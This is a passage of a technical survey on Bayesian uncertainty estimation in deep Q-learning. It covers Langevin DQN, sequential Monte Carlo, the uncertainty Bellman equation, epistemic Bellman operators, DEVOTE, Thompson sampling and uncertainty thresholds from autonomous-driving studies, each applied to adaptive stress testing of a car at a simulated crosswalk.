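The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network at a peak of the posterior, measures how steeply the posterior falls away on each side, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. Epistemic value estimation, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, does this for all the weights of a Q-network. Van der Vaart notes that it keeps only a diagonal covariance, with one variance per weight and no correlations between weights. This keeps the computation manageable, since a full covariance for a million weights would have a trillion entries. The approximation describes only one peak, so its width doesn't reflect whether a very different network would explain the same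 runs equally well.

Langevin sampling adds random noise to the training itself. At each step, Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020), in *Langevin DQN*, change the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla\!\left(\text{average loss on a batch} + \frac{\psi(\theta)}{n}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{n}}\; z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ the number of transitions in the buffer, $\psi$ the negative logarithm of the prior and $z$ a list of standard normal random numbers. Without the last term this is ordinary gradient descent, which settles at a peak. With it, the weights keep wandering, and under suitable conditions they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A hundred times as much data makes the noise ten times smaller, so the wandering narrows as the buffer fills.

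The agent needs only one network and one extra random vector per step, and Dwaracherla and Van Roy report that this is enough for it to explore many steps ahead in Deep Sea. But the network holds only one sample from the distribution at a time. To measure the distribution's width, an engineer would have to store snapshots from far enough apart in training that they aren't nearly identical, and by then the data and the targets have changed too. *Provable and Practical* (2023) describes a successor method that takes several noisy steps at a time where Langevin DQN takes one. The successor usually did better in Atari games with sparse rewards, such as Gravitar and Venture, and about equally well in games with frequent rewards.

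### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo treats the ensemble as a sample from the posterior and moves the whole sample each time the posterior changes. Van der Vaart built an agent on it, SMC-DQN, with ten networks that start as random draws from the prior. When new transitions arrive, the program doesn't jump straight to the new posterior. It raises the likelihood $L$ of the new data to a power $\tau$ that climbs in stages from 0 to 1:

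$$p_\tau(\theta) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\, L(\theta)^{\tau}.$$

At each stage, SMC-DQN reweights the networks by how well they fit the new data, then moves each one with noisy gradient (Langevin) steps. The standard algorithm also resamples at every stage, copying the networks that fit well and dropping those that fit badly. SMC-DQN resamples less often because copying makes the networks less diverse. To encourage exploration, it also ignores the weights and chooses uniformly at random which network the agent follows. The theory therefore applies more fully to the sample of networks than to the agent's behaviour.

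The drawback is computing time. After every 128 transitions, each of the ten networks takes a hundred noisy gradient steps on the final distribution alone. The program also repeats the procedure whenever the target networks change, because new targets mean a new posterior. The agent keeps every transition it has seen.

One test in the dissertation compares the methods' spreads directly, on a regression problem outside reinforcement learning. The data came from exactly the prior and noise type that the methods assume. The reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow and accurate sampling method. The spread from sequential Monte Carlo resembled the reference more closely than the spread from an ensemble with prior functions.

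The reinforcement learning tests compare rewards, with ten networks in every ensemble. SMC-DQN beat the plain ensemble on all four tasks. Against the ensemble with prior functions the results were mixed:

- On a 30 × 30 Deep Sea, and on a 20 × 20 version in which moves to the right sometimes fail, the two did about equally well.
- On the cart-pole swing-up, SMC-DQN learned the task and the ensemble with prior functions did not, even when van der Vaart enlarged the random networks.
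- On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they learned equally fast at first and SMC-DQN ended with a slightly better policy.

The swing-up result calls for some caution. Van der Vaart raised the noise setting $\sigma_\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 for that task because its rewards are larger, and an ensemble with prior functions had already learned a similar task in 2018. The dissertation suggests that the posterior's strength does not help in Deep Sea. Each square has its own code, so nothing learned about one square should carry over to another, but a Bayesian posterior over shared weights generalises between them anyway. The crosswalk scene has continuous positions and speeds, which makes it closer to the tasks on which SMC-DQN performed better.

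Two further runs tested reduced versions of the agent. The version with only the noisy gradient steps, run as ten independent chains, never found the reward in the 30 × 30 Deep Sea. The version without the extra pass after each change of targets found the reward later and less reliably than the full method. Van der Vaart observes that these more elaborate approximations have not been widely adopted because they often fail to beat a simple ensemble and are harder to implement and tune.

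## How uncertainty about later states reaches earlier ones

The methods described so far treat learning Q-values as regression, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Ordinary regression uses measurements as labels, but Q-learning uses temporal-difference targets. Most of each target is itself an estimate, so a state can collect thousands of labels that agree with one another but are all wrong.

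Suppose the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb 10,000 times and always reached the same spot in the road. From there it nearly always walked on, and it stopped in front of the car only twice. If stopping is the better move, the estimated value of stepping off the kerb depends on those two trials. A Bayesian last layer would still give stepping off a very narrow value distribution, because the targets do not affect the variance.

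Searching for failures makes this problem worse. In adaptive stress testing, the disturbance model fixes the reward for each ordinary step in advance, so the adversary has little to learn about it. But the adversary doesn't find out whether a run will end in a collision until the last step. Every run also starts in or near the same state, so the adversary samples the first states most heavily, even though their values depend on endings it may have reached once or never.

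### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The remedy is to pass uncertainty backwards along with value. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed how to do this for variances. In the simplest case, action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to $s'$, where the policy takes $a'$. With $\mu$ for the expected reward,

$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

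Both terms on the right are uncertain, and the variance of their sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,Q(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\,\mu(s,a) + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}\,Q(s',a') + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu(s,a),\, Q(s',a')\big).$$

The discount factor appears squared because variance is in squared units. If the error in the reward estimate has nothing to do with the errors further on, the covariance is zero and the first two terms remain. An action that can lead to several next states calls for an average over them, which gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

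$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a').$$

Here $u$ is the variance of the Q-value, $\pi(a'\mid s')$ is the probability that the policy takes $a'$ in $s'$, and $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the posterior. The local variance $\nu$ covers what is unknown about this one step's expected reward and where the step leads. The name comes from the ordinary Bellman equation, which links the values themselves in the same way.

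O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, which is never smaller than the true posterior variance. It can be much larger. One reason is that the equation uses the average of the variances, which is at least as large as the variance of the average. Another is that their local term replaces the unknown later Q-values with the largest value any run could reach, $Q_{\max}$. Under standard priors, their bound on the local variance after $n$ visits is $(\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2 |S|)/n$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the reward and $|S|$ is the number of possible next states. With Q-values as large as the crosswalk's penalty of 10,000, this bound still allows a local standard deviation of 100 or more after 10,000 visits to the same state and action.

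The proof requires mean rewards within a known range, a fixed policy, and runs that never return to an earlier state. The last condition is easy to meet by including the time step in the state. The proof also requires that data about one state give no information about the others, an assumption that *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) lists separately. This holds for a table with a separate entry for each state, but not for a neural network, which is useful because it generalises from one state to its neighbours.

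The fixed policy also limits what $u$ measures in a search for failures, because the equation weights each later action by the probability that the policy takes it. If the adversary's policy never has the pedestrian stop in front of the car, uncertainty about stopping gets a weight of zero, and $u$ at the kerb can be tiny. The adversary then has an accurate estimate of its current policy's performance, but a single untried action could still cause a collision.

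Luis and colleagues found a local term that makes the equation exact. It subtracts the part of the spread in later values that comes from chance in the environment or the policy, which the earlier bounds included. In a toy problem with four equally likely versions of the environment, the true variance at the first state is 15.7, and the tightest earlier bound gives 21.3. The corrected local term can be negative. In this problem it is −0.6, compared with 5.0 before the correction. The gap between the earlier bound and the true variance disappears when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. Both are deterministic in the crosswalk scene if the adversary always takes its highest-valued action, so the correction matters less for stress testing than for most uses.

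For deep networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the Q-network a second output that learns $u$ much as the first learns Q. Its target is a local variance, from a last-layer formula like the one in the previous section, plus $\gamma^2$ times its own estimate for the next state and action. They call this "firmly in the territory of heuristic", since Atari games break most of the assumptions. The method still beat ordinary deep Q-learning on 51 of 57 games. These scores are not evidence that the uncertainty had the right scale, because a parameter search chose the factor of 0.01 that multiplied the standard deviation when the agent selected actions.

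Learning $u$ this way also takes time, because each update moves uncertainty back by only one step. A version that moved it back 150 steps at once raised the median score from 95 to 126 per cent of an expert human's. In a long crosswalk run, the early states could look well tested only because the uncertainty near the car hadn't reached those early states yet.

### Fifty steps

The independence assumption has a large effect on the width. Take a run of 50 steps with a local standard deviation of 0.1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99. If the local errors are independent, their variances add up, each with the discount squared:

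$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{49} 0.99^{2k}\times 0.1^2} \approx 0.56.$$

If the errors are perfectly correlated, so that every step is too high or too low together, the standard deviations add up instead:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{49} 0.99^{k}\times 0.1 \approx 3.95.$$

The second figure is seven times the first, from the same local uncertainty.

Adding standard deviations when the errors are independent makes the agent explore more than it needs to. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared an action that ends the run at once with one that starts a chain of $H$ steps, where both had the same total uncertainty. Methods that add an exploration bonus proportional to the local standard deviation at each step overstate the chain's uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The agent would then have to try the chain $H$ times as often as the other action before the two bonuses were equal.

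A neural network that mispredicts how hard the car will brake from ten metres away probably makes a similar error at nine and a half. Errors along a run then have the same sign more often than not, and the true standard deviation lies somewhere between 0.56 and 3.95. The uncertainty Bellman equation still gives 0.56, which is an upper bound when errors are independent but can be far too low here. An engineer who relies on it could stop testing too early.

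Ensembles can capture the correlations between value errors at successive states without a formula, provided that each member learns from its own target. Suppose five networks estimate the next state's value as −18, −19, −20, −21 and −22, and the step to that state has a reward of −0.5. With separate targets and no discounting, they learn values from −18.5 to −22.5 for the earlier state, and the standard deviation stays at 1.4. If they all learn from the average instead, they all learn −20.5 and the standard deviation falls to zero. With separate targets, a member that overestimates one state's value carries that error into its estimate for the state before, so correlated errors accumulate as they should.

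*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) compares separate and shared targets for ensemble members on a small chain problem and on harder tasks, all with a fixed data set. On the chain, separate targets gave wider distributions to states from which the policy would move into regions with little data. Shared targets, set to the lowest member's estimate, approximated the lower edge of those distributions fairly well. On the harder tasks, shared targets completely failed to produce a successful policy, although the two programs differed in only two lines. Bootstrapped DQN and SUNRISE both use separate targets.

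*Utilizing Maximum Mean Discrepancy Barycenter for Propagating the Uncertainty of Value Functions* (Roy and Das, 2024) instead keeps a distribution for each Q-value and blends it with the target's distribution at every update. In the version with normal distributions, the old variance has weight $(1-\alpha)^2$ and the next state's variance has weight $\alpha^2\gamma^2$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With constant $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, repeated updates leave the earlier state with only about 5 per cent of the later state's variance, because the rule treats repeated updates from the same uncertain target as independent evidence. Roy and Das report good results for exploration in small problems and Atari games, but this variance would be a poor guide to how much testing remains.

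### Whether the alternation settles

A deep Bayesian agent computes a posterior over its Q-network while holding a distribution over target networks fixed, then uses that posterior as the new distribution over target networks and repeats. Van der Vaart points out that this process was not guaranteed to converge. If its outcome depended on the agent's random initial networks, the same test data would support posteriors of different widths, so there would be no single posterior given the data.

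In 2025, van der Vaart, Matthijs Spaan and Neil Yorke-Smith answered the question for a simplified setting by treating one full round as a single operation on distributions. Start with a distribution $P$ over complete tables of Q-values. Draw a table $Q$ from it, apply the usual update $B$ (reward plus discounted next value) to every entry, and add random noise $\varepsilon$ for the local uncertainty that the data leave. The results have a new distribution,

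$$\mathcal{B}P = \mathrm{Law}\big(B(Q) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad Q \sim P, \quad \varepsilon \text{ independent of } Q,$$

where "Law" means "the distribution of". The operation $\mathcal{B}$ is an epistemic Bellman operator.

The main theorem is that $\mathcal{B}$ is a contraction. The ordinary update $B$ reduces the distance between any two tables of Q-values to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. The theorem extends this to distributions, measuring the distance between them by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. The proof pairs draws from the two distributions as closely as possible and adds the same noise to both members of each pair. The noise cancels in the difference, leaving the difference between two ordinary updates, which is at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the original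 draws.

Repeated rounds therefore lead to the same fixed point from every starting distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point to 1 per cent of its initial value. With $\gamma = 1$, where the adversary's total reward equals the log probability of the run, the contraction argument fails. If runs have a fixed number of steps, the distributions still converge, because the starting distribution has no effect after that many rounds.

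The fixed point is easiest to describe for a fixed policy, where the update has the form $B(Q) = AQ + b$. If the noise averages zero, the mean of the fixed point is the ordinary solution for the Q-values, and its covariance satisfies

$$\Sigma = A\,\Sigma\,A^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon.$$

This is close to the uncertainty Bellman equation, with the covariances between different states included.

The theorem guarantees that the alternation settles, but not that the noise model matches how the errors arise, so even a unique answer can have the wrong width. In the 50-step example, the formula gives the first state a standard deviation of 0.56, even if the noise is perfectly correlated across states. The operator draws new noise in every round, so the errors that reach the first state from different steps come from different rounds and are independent. If each ensemble member instead kept one draw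 of the noise throughout training, its errors would accumulate along the run, and the standard deviation across members would be the full 3.95.

When the agent picks the best action instead of following a fixed policy, the fixed point is also biased upwards. If two actions each have a true value of −20 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the larger estimate averages about −17.2. Each round passes this excess back to earlier states. In a random problem with 30 states and 5 actions, van der Vaart found that the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise. An adversary with this bias would overestimate its expected return most where it had the least data. Using one sample to choose the action and an independent sample to estimate its value removed the bias in the experiments, though van der Vaart only conjectures that this version is also a contraction.

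The theorem applies to Q-values stored in a table, with distributions of any shape. A deep agent has to approximate the result of each round in a form it can store, such as ten networks or a normal distribution over weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the errors this adds. The theorem does cover other update rules with the contraction property, including one from proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method. A deep adversary like those in the crosswalk studies could therefore represent its uncertainty with the separate network that estimates its values.

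### A posterior over Bellman operators

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, had already argued that a posterior trained on such targets describes uncertainty about the Bellman operator. This operator takes a whole Q-function and returns a new one, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Their reason is that each target is a noisy sample of the operator's output for the agent's current network, whereas earlier methods had treated it as a noisy sample of the true Q-value.

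The distribution at the kerb is narrow because the 10,000 transitions establish very precisely what stepping off is worth if the current estimate for the next state is right. They contain almost no evidence on whether that estimate is right, so an engineer who read the width as uncertainty about the Q-value itself would underestimate that uncertainty.

Fellows and colleagues prove that as the number of samples goes to infinity, this posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the network can represent. They also give a Bayesian reason for target networks. The Q-function and the operator's output for it are both unknown, and the Q-function should follow that output slowly. The target network, an older copy that deep Q-learning keeps for stability, does roughly this. Earlier Bayesian accounts did not include it.

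They tested this on two continuous control tasks, Mountain Car and the cart-pole swing-up, where the reward comes only after hundreds of well-chosen steps and large actions are penalized. Their agent, an ensemble with prior functions, solved both tasks with all five random seeds. A variant that merged the two unknowns into one solved neither task, and its uncertainty estimates were unstable and didn't narrow as data came in.

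Van der Vaart's result holds for any finite data set, but only for tables. Fellows and colleagues allow neural networks, but their result describes the limit of infinite data, where no epistemic uncertainty remains. It also assumes that the sampled states come either from a distribution that reaches the whole state space or from a process that settles into a stable pattern of visits. An engineer testing a car has a finite number of runs, and whether they reach the whole state space is part of what the test is meant to find out. Neither result shows that a deep adversary's width is right when the engineer has to decide whether to stop testing.

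### How a prior function leaks into the target

Prior functions cause trouble of their own once the labels are estimates. Write each ensemble member's Q-value as $f+g$, where $g$ is the fixed random part. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, put this sum into the temporal-difference error and collect the terms:

$$r + \gamma\,(f+g)(s',a') - (f+g)(s,a) = \tilde r + \gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a),$$

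$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

The trainable part therefore does ordinary temporal-difference learning with an altered reward $\tilde r$. In a made-up example, the real reward is −0.5, $g$ is 4 at the current step and −3 at the next, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The altered reward is then −7.47, and −6.97 of that is noise from the random network.

In an exact table this would be harmless. Along a run, the $\gamma g$ from one step cancels the $-g$ from the next, leaving only the $-g$ of the starting point, which $f$ has to learn anyway. A network that fits each step imperfectly loses part of the cancellation, and its later updates build on the leftover noise. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this made value estimates unstable. On a simulated running robot called Cheetah, ordinary training overestimated the value of the initial state, most of all with random networks that varied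 quickly from one state to the next.

Their method, DEVOTE, separates the jobs that $f$ had been doing together. With $z$ as the index of the ensemble member, the Q-value becomes

$$Q_z(s,a) = b(s,a) + h_z(s,a) + c_z(s,a) + g_z(s,a).$$

The base network $b$ learns the value of the real rewards and is the same for every member. The corrector $c_z$ learns to cancel the prior function $g_z$. Whatever the corrector fails to cancel is the residual, $c_z + g_z$, and the network $h_z$ learns how much of it lies ahead. The temporal uncertainty difference loss trains each part on its own squared error:

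$$\big(r + \gamma \bar b(s',a') - b(s,a)\big)^2 + \big(c_z(s,a) + g_z(s,a)\big)^2 + \big(\gamma(\bar h_z + \bar c_z + g_z)(s',a') - h_z(s,a)\big)^2.$$

A bar marks a target network. Expanding the ordinary loss for the same four-part network gives these three squares plus the products between them. DEVOTE drops the products because they allow an error in one part to offset an error in another, which is how the prior gets into the reward estimate. With sufficiently flexible networks and fixed targets, anything that minimises the split loss also minimises the ordinary one. The reverse isn't true, because the ordinary loss constrains only the sum of the parts.

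The residual is close to zero where the adversary has data and stays away from zero where it has none. Once training settles, the part of the Q-value that differs between members is the expected discounted sum of residuals along the rest of the run:

$$(h_z + c_z + g_z)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(c_z+g_z)(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The members then disagree in unfamiliar states and in familiar states that lead to them. This has the same structure as the uncertainty Bellman equation, with a local part and a part from later states, and needs no model of the environment. It also makes no independence assumption, so a member's residuals all add up if they are positive for fifty steps and partly cancel if they change sign.

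The local part is less Bayesian than it appears, because the corrector learns from the visited states and the fixed random network, and never from the outcomes of the runs. No noise setting like $\sigma_\epsilon$ keeps the distribution wide after a single visit. Given enough training steps on the same buffer, the residual at a state the pedestrian has visited once can shrink as far as at one visited a thousand times. The width therefore depends on how long the networks have trained as well as on the amount of testing. Diaz-Bone and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee of calibration.

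### From a posterior to an exploration signal

The version of DEVOTE that explores best makes one more change. In the third term of the loss, it replaces the residual with its absolute value:

$$\big(\gamma(|\bar c_z + g_z| + \bar h_z)(s',a') - h_z(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Now $h_z$ learns the total size of the residuals ahead, so positive and negative ones no longer cancel. The agent adds this total and the absolute residual at the current step to the base value, and averages over the members. This gives a bonus to actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. In experiments without task reward, the change helped the agent reach more of a spiral maze and a wider range of velocities with the Cheetah robot.

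The bonus works well for exploration because it is large whenever something new is within reach, whichever direction the random networks point. This also means that it is no longer a posterior, because every member adds a positive amount to the base value and none represents the possibility that the true value is lower. The base network and the bonus also refer to different policies, one that goes on to pursue reward and one that goes on exploring.

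The size of the absolute version's bonus also means something different from the spread across the members. If the residuals in the 50-step example were independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the signed version would give a spread of 0.56. The absolute version would give an average bonus of about 3.2, because the errors have an average absolute size of 0.08 and none of them cancel.

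Taking absolute values can remove the spread across members entirely. Suppose two members have residuals of +2 and −2 in a state the pedestrian has never reached. They disagree strongly, as they should. With absolute values, both residuals are 2 and the disagreement is zero. An engineer could use the absolute version to send the adversary towards untested parts of the crossing, but would have to use the signed version to measure the adversary's confidence in a Q-value.

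## From uncertain values to an uncertain adversarial policy

Sidrane wrote about the confidence of the adversarial policy, whereas the methods described so far produce distributions over Q-values. Comparing actions gets from one to the other. Take one network from the ensemble, or one draw from the posterior, and find the action with the highest value in each state. These actions make up the greedy policy of that draw. Doing the same for every draw gives a distribution over policies, and the probability that an action is best in a state is the share of draws that rank it first:

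$$P(a \text{ is best in } s) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big\{a = \arg\max_{a'} Q_k(s,a')\big\}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of draws, and the term in the sum is 1 if draw $k$ ranks $a$ first and 0 otherwise. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) defines action probabilities the same way, using a posterior directly over policies that choose one fixed action in each state. An action's probability then reflects uncertainty about which policy is best rather than randomness added for its own sake.

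Suppose that five networks value two moves of the pedestrian. The numbers are invented, and positive only to make them easier to read.

| Network | Step out | Wait | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Step out |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | Wait |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 | Step out |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | Wait |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 | Step out |
| Mean | 3.94 | 3.44 | Step out |

An adversary that acts on the means, as SUNRISE does after training, would always step out. But stepping out has the higher value in only three of the five networks, so the estimated probability that it is the better move is 60 per cent. The choice matters little, though, because waiting is ahead by only 0.3 and 0.2 in the other two. Averaged over all five, stepping out is worth 0.1 less than each network's highest-valued move.

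Five networks give only a coarse estimate of this probability. If an action had a 55 per cent posterior probability of being best, five independent draws would still all rank it first about one time in twenty.

The count also varies from one training update to the next. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared Q-networks playing Atari games with copies from one update earlier and found that the top-ranked action had changed in roughly 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5 per cent of states. Small gaps between the values of the best two actions seem to be part of the cause, because a training method that widens these gaps substantially reduced the changes. At 10 per cent per network, an ensemble of five would average one change of top action for every two states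 at each update. Averaging the counts over many points late in training would be safer than relying on the final networks.

### Confidence in the value and confidence in the choice

Three networks might also give the two moves the values (1, 0), (5, 4) and (9, 8). The value of stepping out is then very uncertain, with estimates from 1 to 9, but the networks agree on the choice because each ranks stepping out first by exactly 1. This can easily happen when both moves lead into the same poorly explored part of the scene, because the networks' errors about that part shift both values together.

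The reverse happens when two moves are almost equally good. If the networks estimate their values as (3.00, 3.01), (3.01, 3.00), (3.02, 3.01) and (2.99, 3.00), they agree on both values to within a few hundredths but split evenly on which is higher. More testing will not settle the choice if the two moves are equivalent.

The ranking depends on the difference between the two values, and the variance of that difference is

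$$\mathrm{Var}(Q_1 - Q_2) = \mathrm{Var}\,Q_1 + \mathrm{Var}\,Q_2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q_1, Q_2).$$

A method that reports only a variance for each action leaves out the last term. The Bayesian last layer has a separate posterior for each action's weights, so with fixed features it treats the two values as independent. If those values were normally distributed with the same means and spreads as the three networks' values, it would give a probability of about 59 per cent that stepping out is better, even though all three networks give stepping out the higher value.

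The kind of confidence a tester needs depends on the question. To report how likely the worst collision from a given start is, the tester needs confidence in the value, because in adaptive stress testing the value stands for the log probability of that collision. Confidence in the choice matters for a narrower question, whether more training would change what the pedestrian does. It can be high long before the value is known. Every swerve carries a penalty known in advance, so all five networks may rank holding course first only because none of them has been trained on a swerve that ended in a collision. Confidence in the choice can also stay low, however long training continues, in states where the pedestrian's actions make no difference, such as after the car has passed. SUNRISE computes the spread of the values, but Sidrane doesn't specify which kind of confidence the proposal means.

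Both measures can miss a failure that every network predicts. Suppose one network values holding course at −10, an early dash at −5 and a late dash at −25, and another swaps the values of the two dashes. Each network ranks a dash first, but the means are −10, −15 and −15, so an adversary acting on the means holds course. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) proves more generally that, for some posteriors, the best memoryless policy under uncertainty takes only actions that no individual model would choose. Such hedging is sensible for a car on a real road, but an adversary in a simulator loses nothing by trying both dashes.

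### Acting on one draw for a whole run

With Thompson sampling, the adversary tries both, because it follows a newly drawn Q-function on each run. Over many runs, it tries each policy roughly in proportion to the posterior probability that the policy is best.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains why the draw should last for the whole run. In its version of Deep Sea, the far corner of an $N \times N$ grid holds either a treasure with a reward of +1 or a bomb with a reward of −1, with equal probability. An agent that acts on its average estimate never goes there, because the average reward in the corner is zero and getting there carries a penalty. An agent that adds random moves still needs on the order of $2^N$ runs. With Thompson sampling, about half the draws place a treasure in the corner, and on those runs the agent keeps heading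 for it. The agent is expected to learn the best policy within $2N$ runs, or 40 on a 20 × 20 grid.

Drawing a new sample from the posterior at every step would lose this advantage. If the posterior is split evenly between "always left" and "always right", each direction has a probability of one half in every state. Over twenty steps, one draw per run produces only moves to the right half the time, while a fresh draw at each step does so about once in a million runs. The action probabilities in each state therefore don't fully describe the distribution over policies.

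Drawing Q-values once per run isn't enough either if they are drawn separately for each state. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves that if Q-values are independent of each other and, within each state, distributed symmetrically around the same number, the agent carries out any particular sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$, whatever the variances. Thompson sampling with variances from the uncertainty Bellman equation has this problem because the equation supplies no correlations. A pedestrian who has to wait, dash and stop at the right moments to cause a collision would find it no faster than by tossing coins. The paper's method keeps the correlations, and it beat the method based on the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of 49 Atari games.

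Janz and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling depends only on the distribution over greedy policies. Adding the same random number to the values of all actions in a state makes those values less certain without changing their ranking, so the adversary would explore exactly as before, even though its uncertainty about the values is now wrong.

### How driving studies set a threshold

Acting on a confidence estimate requires choosing a threshold. A group at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo did this for simulated vehicles, using ensembles of ten Q-networks with prior functions. They measured uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of an action's Q-values across the networks divided by their mean. The vehicle takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those whose coefficient of variation is below the threshold. If every action is above it,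 the vehicle falls back on a cautious manoeuvre such as braking.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a 16-metre truck on a one-way, three-lane highway. Towards the end of training, the coefficient for the chosen action settled at about 0.01 in ordinary traffic, so they set the threshold at 0.02. They then put the truck into situations that it had never met:

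- With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient rose above 0.2.
- With a stationary car ahead, the networks' highest-valued action was to keep going, which would have caused a crash. The coefficient crossed the threshold as soon as the car came within sensor range, and the truck braked in time. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent braked too late.
- With a car approaching from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane, the coefficient for changing lanes exceeded 0.025 until the car had passed, so the truck waited.

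These are individual demonstrations, and they don't give a collision rate.

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) reports a typical coefficient of 0.04 for a car at an intersection, with 99 per cent of values below 0.15, and sets the threshold at 0.2. The trained agent crashed occasionally in the 100 test runs without the threshold, but never with it. The threshold also prevented most collisions when the other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. It is ten times the threshold for the highway, so the number has no meaning outside the task where it was set. In the example with five networks, stepping out has a coefficient of 0.06, which is below the intersection threshold but above the highway one.

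The later *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) instead used separate variance thresholds for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It tested a truck at an intersection with dense traffic and blocked views, in 1,000 runs for each of five random seeds.

| Agent | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble with prior functions, no threshold | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
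| Ensemble that models both uncertainties, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| The same, aleatoric threshold only | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| The same, both thresholds | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the reduction in collisions from the thresholds came from the one on aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects randomness in the traffic. The epistemic threshold mattered more when the cars were faster than any in training. In that test, which used the ensemble with prior functions, lowering the threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but more runs ended with the truck still waiting. Part of the benefit must come from the waiting itself, since a truck that stops more often collides less, regardless of why it stops.

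### A threshold from human takeovers

The Hoel studies measure confidence in values, whereas the imitation-learning method HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) measures confidence in the choice of action. *HG-DAgger* trained an ensemble of networks to drive a car between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Each network outputs a steering angle and a speed. The "doubt" in a situation is the Euclidean norm of the variances of these outputs, $\lVert \mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2$, where $C$ is their covariance matrix.

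The program records the doubt at each human takeover during training. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these records, because these come from a policy close to the final one. Since the threshold is a mean, some of those takeovers happened at a doubt below it, and the finished rule would classify those situations as safe.

The threshold separated safer situations from riskier ones. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy from similar positions on either side of it. The policy collided about 0.6 times per kilometre below the threshold and about 7.5 times above it. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre below the threshold and 12 times above it.

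A measure like doubt would suit the pedestrian adversary, whose actions consist of six continuous numbers. Five networks would almost never propose exactly the same six numbers, so counting how many rank an action first would be useless, but the variance of their proposals would still measure how far apart they are. That variance needs careful interpretation, because proposals that are far apart may be equally good ways to cause a collision. Their average may also be a poor action, since averaging "dash now" and "dash in two seconds" may not cause a collision.

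### When the adversary is the learner

All these thresholds concern the driving agent's confidence, and they don't carry over directly to an adversary, partly for arithmetical reasons. Rewards in the crosswalk scene are never positive, so the mean Q-value and the coefficient of variation are normally negative, and every action would pass a test for being below 0.2. Taking the absolute value fixes the sign, but the most likely collisions have values near zero, and dividing by a number near zero makes the coefficient very large. The adversary would therefore look least confident about the most likely failures. For example, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.01 when the mean is −50 and 1 when the mean is −0.5.

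A threshold on the standard deviation avoids this, and in adaptive stress testing it has a natural unit. With the original log-likelihood reward and no discounting, an error of 1 in the value of a run that ends in failure corresponds to an error of a factor of about 2.7 in its probability. A tester who wants that probability to within a factor of ten could require an error below 2.3. Such a threshold is easier to justify than a coefficient of 0.02, but it only helps if the standard deviation is calibrated, so that it reflects the actual error.

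The Hoel method also chooses the cut-off for a different purpose. It treats the uncertainty that remains after training as normal and looks for situations where uncertainty is higher. This is reasonable for a truck, because the aim is to recognise unfamiliar traffic. But if testers set an adversary's threshold this way, nearly every state the adversary usually visits will pass by construction, even if it stopped learning too early.

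High uncertainty may not coincide with danger either. Kelly and colleagues expected uncertainty to be high in risky places partly because human drivers avoid them, which leaves little data there. An adversary seeks out such places, so its data may be densest just before a collision and sparsest in the harmless parts of the scene. High uncertainty would then mark a place that needs more runs, and the adversary would have no reason to fall back on a cautious action, since a simulated crash does no harm.

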